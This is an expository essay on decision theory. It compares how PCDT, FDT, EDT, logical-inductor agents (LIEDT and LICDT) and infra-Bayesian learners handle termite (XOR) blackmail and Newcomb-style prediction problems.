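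Under this definition, PCDT and FDT give different recommendations to some twins. Suppose a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. Both agents get their policy from the whiteboard, so PCDT recommends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. If the professor instead writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently build identical agents, each agent has its own policy node. Changing one would not change the other, so PCDT recommends defecting. An FDT agent that knows both run the same function cooperates in either case. Whether this difference is a flaw in PCDT depends on whether a match without a common physical source should count. FDT's example of calculators on opposite sides of the universe was meant to show that it should.

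Barnett also disputes Soares and Fallenstein's claim that a theory that chooses policies by their causal effects fails in Retro Blackmail. In that problem, a researcher has copied an AI system's original code before the system can rewrite itself. If the policy node is the original code, it causes both the researcher's forecast and the system's later choice to rewrite itself, so a PCDT system rewrites itself to refuse. A follower of CDT will object that code written long ago is as fixed as the money in box B. Under PCDT, the agent supposes something possible instead of something impossible, but she still supposes a different past, which her present act cannot cause.

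It is also unclear what counts as part of a policy. Termites in a wall are much easier to exclude than the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Barnett concedes that if the lesion counted as part of the smoker's policy, PCDT would imply that she should not smoke, and that any general rule for excluding it looks worryingly arbitrary.

### The missing arrow

None of these graphs has an arrow from the homeowner's policy or output to the termites. Adding even a weak one could reverse the verdict, since at a 1% prior, paying becomes the better choice if refusing raises the probability of termites by more than 0.099 percentage points. A critic can complain that a follower of FDT assumes the answer when she draws the graph. The critic is right that the formula needs the graph to recommend refusing. The objection would be serious if the only reason to leave out the arrow were that refusing seems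 right.

In the story, the sender investigates the house and then decides whether to write, and nothing she does afterwards affects the termites. This is an independent reason to leave out an arrow from her decision to the termites. Followers of CDT, who have no stake in defending FDT, leave out a causal arrow for the same reason.

An experiment could check this by assigning decision rules to agents at random, which MacDermott and colleagues suggest as a way to learn the rules' effects. Suppose that, before the sender investigated, someone randomly made half of a large group of homeowners payers and the other half refusers. The two groups would get very different numbers of letters, but termites would be about equally common in both. Random assignment would also remove any accidental link between people's policies and the age of their houses. In Newcomb's problem, the same experiment would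 change how many boxes the predictor filled. Yudkowsky's test with binding commitments gives the same result, because a follower of CDT would turn down an early commitment to pay the sender, since it would not protect her from anything.

Experiments of this kind detect only physical influence. Assigning a new rule to one of two independently built twins would not change the other, even if FDT is right that their choices depend on each other. So the experiment cannot rule out a purely logical arrow into the termites. To rule that out, the homeowner has to rely on the fact that nothing in her walls computes or models her decision.

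The principle that *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* calls Statewise Dominance supports refusing to pay, and it doesn't require a logical graph. It applies to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, that the agent's choice does not causally affect. If she would never prefer option A to option B after learning which possibility is true, and would prefer B in at least one case, she should prefer B before learning which is true. The homeowner would keep her $1,000 whatever an inspection found, so she should keep it now.

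The principle does not obviously commit her to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it concerns what she would prefer after learning the facts, and a follower of FDT who sees the million dollars still takes one box. EDT violates the principle, because its followers pay a fallible sender but would refuse after an inspection. If the sender is right 99% of the time and the prior probability of termites is 1%, a follower of EDT would give up nearly $499,000 to avoid the inspection, because she would refuse to pay after it and refusing is strong evidence of termites.

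The *Trilemma* post applies the same reasoning to a variant it calls OR Blackmail. An email arrives if the recipient has termites, or would pay $1,000 on receiving it, or both. She initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she has termites, which would cost her $100,000. A payer always gets the email and learns nothing from it, while a refuser gets it only if she has termites. Under EDT she therefore pays, because her expected loss given the email is $51,000 if she pays and $100,000 if she refuses. But a policy of paying costs $1,000 more on average than a policy of refusing, because her policy does not affect whether she has termites.

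The only disputed arrow in the termite graph runs from the homeowner's output to the letter, and she refuses to pay whether or not the graph includes it. In Newcomb's problem, the case for taking one box depends entirely on the corresponding arrow, so a skeptic about logical dependence who removed it would need a substitute, such as Barnett's policy node.

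## Whether an agent can learn which dependencies are logical

The homeowner can leave out an arrow from her decision to the termites because she knows from the story how the sender works. An agent without this knowledge would have to learn from experience what depends on its decisions. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that both MIRI and academic philosophers separate learning a model of the world from choosing an act given that model, and then ignore the learning. EDT, CDT and FDT all start from an agent that already has the knowledge it needs, in whatever form the theory uses.

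### The letter as a repeated problem

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds of XOR blackmail. Each round has a 1% chance of termites, which the agent cannot foresee, and a perfect predictor follows the usual sending rule. The agent sees whether a letter has come, pays or refuses if it has, and then finds out whether the house has termites. On average, two fixed policies would produce these records.

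| | Always pays | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Letters** | 990 | 10 |
| **Letters followed by termites** | 0 | 10 |
| **Termites without a letter** | 10 | 0 |
| **Termites in total** | 10 | 10 |

An agent that studies only the rounds with letters will find that it has termites whenever it refuses to pay and never when it pays. The sender creates this pattern by choosing when to send a letter, and more rounds make it look more convincing. The evidence against paying comes from the rounds without letters, when the agent had nothing to decide.

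The agent could instead try each policy for a long stretch and compare its average losses over all rounds. That would work, but slowly. Refusing saves only $990 a round, while chance infestations make the losses vary by about $100,000, so the agent would need roughly 80,000 rounds of each policy before the difference stood out. The number of policies also doubles with each additional kind of letter that needs a yes-or-no decision, so 20 kinds give more than a million policies. Kosoy grants that blind trial and error over policies eventually succeeds, but thinks it fails to meet the goal of building agents that exploit regularities in the world.

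### Agents that predict themselves

A perfect predictor knows what the agent's program will output, which is a mathematical fact. To reason about such a predictor, the agent therefore needs probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet settled. A procedure called a logical inductor assigns them. It might give each possible value of some distant digit of π a probability of 10%, then revise this once it has had time to calculate. Its probabilities converge in the long run, and no efficient method can keep finding systematic errors in them. Some of these claims are about the output of the agent's own program, so the agent can be uncertain about its own decision and learn to predict it.

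Researchers around MIRI used logical inductors to build an evidential decision theory, LIEDT, and a causal one, LICDT. Both need a way to evaluate acts that the agent expects not to take, so the agent explores, which means it occasionally takes an act to learn about it. It explores whenever a sentence S is true, and S is defined to be true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below some small number ε. The inductor would learn to raise its estimates if they were regularly below ε, because such sentences would then be true, and to lower them if they were regularly above ε, because the sentences would then be false. It can therefore do little better than to assign exploration a probability of ε. This keeps every act's probability above zero, so the agent can always condition on it.

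The two theories evaluate an act *a* differently:

LIEDT: E(U | ACT = *a*)

LICDT: E(U | ACT = *a*, the agent is exploring)

LICDT is supposed to work like a randomized trial. If the agent evaluates paying using only the rounds in which it paid at random, its usual reasons for paying should not distort the result.

Neither theory behaves as its name suggests. Abram Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the same inductor as the agent, and fills box B with a probability equal to the inductor's estimate that the agent will take one box. A LIEDT agent knows this estimate before it acts, so its act tells it nothing more about the money, and it takes both boxes to gain the extra $1,000. Knowing the estimate removes the correlation between its act and the money, much as in the tickle defense.

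Demski then shows that LICDT pays when a perfect predictor sends the blackmail letter. In his version the sender asks for $500,000, half of what the termites would cost. The agent looks back at the rounds in which it received a letter and explored, and finds that there were no termites whenever it paid and termites whenever it refused. It concludes that paying costs $500,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. With a 1% chance of termites, this policy loses an average of $505,000 a round, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing.

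The randomized trial fails because the sender predicts even the agent's random choices before deciding whether to write, so her rule for sending letters has already selected which exploration rounds contain one. Randomly assigning policies before she acts would avoid this selection.

A predictor who knows no more about the agent than the agent does could not foresee its random choices. The agent could then tell from the letter alone whether it had termites, so it would learn to refuse. Demski says, without a full proof, that an agent following either theory pays a perfect blackmailer but refuses a fallible one of this kind, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor is perfect.

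### The law of logical causality

Demski had already proposed a principle that fits this behavior and called it the law of logical causality. Under this law, if learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat that event as causally downstream of the act.

The law applies to agents that know their own policies. A lesion that influences such an agent only through its desires can still count as upstream of the act, by the reasoning of the tickle defense. The agent's prediction of its act can change only in response to something that provides information about the act that the agent lacks. A perfect predictor provides such information, and so does a lesion that makes the hand tremble after the agent has decided. Under the law, that lesion counts as downstream. Demski's reasoning is that an agent that assumes it can experiment on itself by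 acting at random will never learn to treat such things as causes of its act.

An agent has received the termite letter and thinks it is 90% likely to pay. If it learned that the house had termites, the sending rule would imply that it will refuse, and the probability of paying would drop to 0. If it learned that the house was sound, the probability would rise to 100%. Learning about the termites changes its prediction of its own act, so under the law the termites are downstream of the act. An agent following CDT lets everything downstream vary with its choice. In its model, paying therefore removes the termites, so it pays.

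This result is strong evidence against using the law as a test for logical dependency. Before the letter arrives, news of termites would not change the agent's estimate of how it would respond to a letter, and the law gives no reason to treat the termites as dependent on that response. The agent infers this dependency only because it has conditioned on the letter. The law describes well what an exploring agent will come to believe about a perfect predictor, but here the belief is false. Demski presented the law as rough and in need of a formal statement.

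In later work he suggested that an agent's hypotheticals should not contain errors that experience could systematically correct. This requirement does not settle the case either. An agent that always pays expects no termites after paying, and an agent that always refuses expects termites after refusing. Both are right every time. They disagree about what would have happened if they had done the opposite, but neither does the opposite often enough to find out.

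Demski thought the letter calls for updateless reasoning because the blackmailer, unlike Newcomb's predictor, may have to show a copy of the agent a letter that she never sends to the real agent. An agent that sees a letter should therefore evaluate its policy as a whole or doubt that the letter is real, and the two approaches can be equivalent.

### Refusing because it expects to pay

Some time after his result about LICDT, Demski noticed that both theories can refuse a perfect blackmailer after all, depending on how they explore. Suppose the agent follows a rule he calls p-chicken: whenever it is more than 1 − ε sure of what it will do, it does something else. The name comes from proof-based decision theories, in which an agent that can prove what it will do must do the opposite.

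The argument assumes that termites are much rarer than ε. It supposes, for contradiction, that the agent would pay in at least a fraction ε of rounds. Since termites are rare, almost all of these rounds bring a letter, and the agent pays. It can refuse a letter only in the rare rounds with termites. Paid letters therefore greatly outnumber refused ones, and after enough rounds the inductor learns that payment nearly always follows a letter. The agent becomes more than 1 − ε sure that it will pay, so the rule makes it refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

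Suppose ε = 10% and the chance of termites is 1%. Over 1,200 rounds, the agent would pay in 100 and refuse in 1,100, with termites equally common in both groups. The sender writes in the 99 sound rounds where the agent would pay and in the 11 infested rounds where it would refuse. The agent therefore pays in response to 99 of the 110 letters, exactly 90%. If it were disposed to pay any more often, its confidence that it will pay would exceed 90% and the rule would force it to refuse. It can therefore be disposed to pay in at most one round in 12.

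In most of the other rounds, the predictor sends nothing because she predicts that a letter would make the agent so sure of paying that it would refuse. At the usual price of $1,000, the agent loses about $10,083 a round, close to the $10,000 that a consistent refuser loses.

Demski calls this a terrible reason for refusing, because the agent refuses only when it is nearly certain that it will pay. That belief is accurate for the letters that arrive. The refusals that would correct it mostly occur in the predictor's reasoning, where the agent never sees them. The agent never recognizes that paying has no effect on termites.

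The result also depends on numbers that should not matter. If *d* is the chance of termites and *f* is the largest share of rounds in which the agent can be disposed to pay, the calculation above generalizes to

*f* / (1 − *f*) = ((1 − ε) / ε) × (*d* / (1 − *d*))

| ε | Chance of termites | Largest share of rounds in which it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
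| 1% | 10% | 91.7% |

*f* is below ε only if the chance of termites is below roughly ε². Where termites are common, the rule gives the agent little protection, even though paying is just as useless there.

The same rule harms the agent in the transparent Newcomb problem. A perfect predictor shows it a full box B only if it would then take one box. If the agent kept seeing full boxes, it would become certain that it takes one box when B is full, and the rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this, so after a limited number of full boxes the agent sees only empty ones. Demski thinks other ways of exploring do only a little better.

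### A hypothesis that contains the prediction

Kosoy traces the problem to the hypotheses that learning agents usually consider. In reinforcement learning, the standard theory of learning by trial and error, an agent acts on an environment and receives observations and rewards. The next observation can depend on anything the agent has done or seen so far, but not on how the agent would respond to an observation it has not yet had. In XOR blackmail, whether the letter arrives depends on how the agent would respond to it.

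Kosoy therefore claims that classical Bayesian learners fail to converge to the best behavior in repeated XOR blackmail. They succeed in the repeated version of Newcomb's original problem, where the agent sees the money only after choosing. It can then learn that taking one box is followed by $1,000,000 and model this as ordinary cause and effect.

Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), she explains that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can contain a complete description of it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves some questions open by containing a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected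 result over the set. Kosoy says in the interview that this basically solves Newcomb's problem and the other puzzles that MIRI had raised.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* models the termite letter in rounds that each begin with a prediction of the agent's policy. The agent assigns no probabilities to the possible predictions. If it then does something the prediction rules out, that is a logical contradiction, and the model deletes the branch along with its probability. The remaining probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction.

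Suppose the agent pays but the predictor expected it to refuse. With probability 1%, the house has termites and a letter comes. The agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this branch and its loss disappear. In the other 99% of cases, no letter comes and the agent loses nothing. Now suppose the agent refuses but the predictor expected it to pay. The 99% of cases with a letter disappear, leaving a 1% chance of termites without a letter, an expected loss of $10,000. When the prediction is correct, the averages are the same as FDT's.

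| | Prediction is "pay" | Prediction is "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| **Agent refuses** | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agent refuses because refusing has the better worst case, $10,000. The loss in a deleted branch counts as zero, the best possible result, so an agent that prepares for the worst never bases its choice on the predictor being wrong.

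Some readers find this too convenient. Earlier versions of the theory gave contradictory branches infinite utility, and one critic complained that the modeler could just as well have crossed those branches out, so the theory returned only what someone had put in. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that the method was just EDT with zero probability assigned to mistaken predictions. Someone replied that this was true for Newcomb's problem but that the two methods differ on other problems. They also differ on the termite letter, because the infra-Bayesian agent in this model compares whole policies and does not condition on the letter.

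The criticism is stronger against the claim that the agent learns the dependency structure. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* shows that if the agent has this model among its hypotheses and achieves low regret, it must converge to refusing. Regret is the gap between the agent's losses and those of the best policy under the hypothesis. But the model already specifies that the chance of termites is 1% whichever policy the predictor expects. The agent is given this independence as part of a hypothesis and has to learn to act well if that hypothesis is true, rather than discover the independence itself.

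That is still more than exploration achieved, because LICDT cannot represent the right answer once it has conditioned on the letter. Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for agents to meet, not a finished algorithm. She pointed to algorithms with good guarantees for simpler repeated choices, but said nobody had yet proposed one for models as general as repeated blackmail may require.

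### Boxes that stay empty

Infra-Bayesian agents succeed in problems that meet a condition called pseudocausality. A problem fails the condition if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. An agent following such a policy would never be in a position to learn that the other response was better. According to a theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems*, if the condition holds and the agent gives enough weight to later rounds, the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model is also the best in the original problem.

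The termite letter meets the condition because paying and refusing differ only in how the agent responds to a letter, and an agent that pays receives a letter in 99% of rounds.

In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, an agent may never learn that the contents of box B depend on how it would respond to seeing the box full. Suppose the agent would take one box if it saw box B full, but the worst-case prediction is that it would take both. It then sees an empty box every time and can never contradict the prediction. Since the model allows this to go on forever, the agent learns to expect an empty box and has no reason to choose one response to a full box over the other.

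A small chance of error by the predictor is enough to help the agent. Suppose that in each round, with probability *e*, she fills the box even for an agent she expects to take both. The first time this happens, an agent that takes one box contradicts her prediction. The mistaken prediction lasts *n* rounds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so in the long run the agent does best by taking one box.

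Kosoy is inclined to think that nobody should expect a learner to succeed in the errorless version. A learner has to abandon a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, and she thinks an agent that kept following the policy the hypothesis recommended would be too updateless. The critic of the deleted branches expected more of learning agents, and Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem that rules this out.
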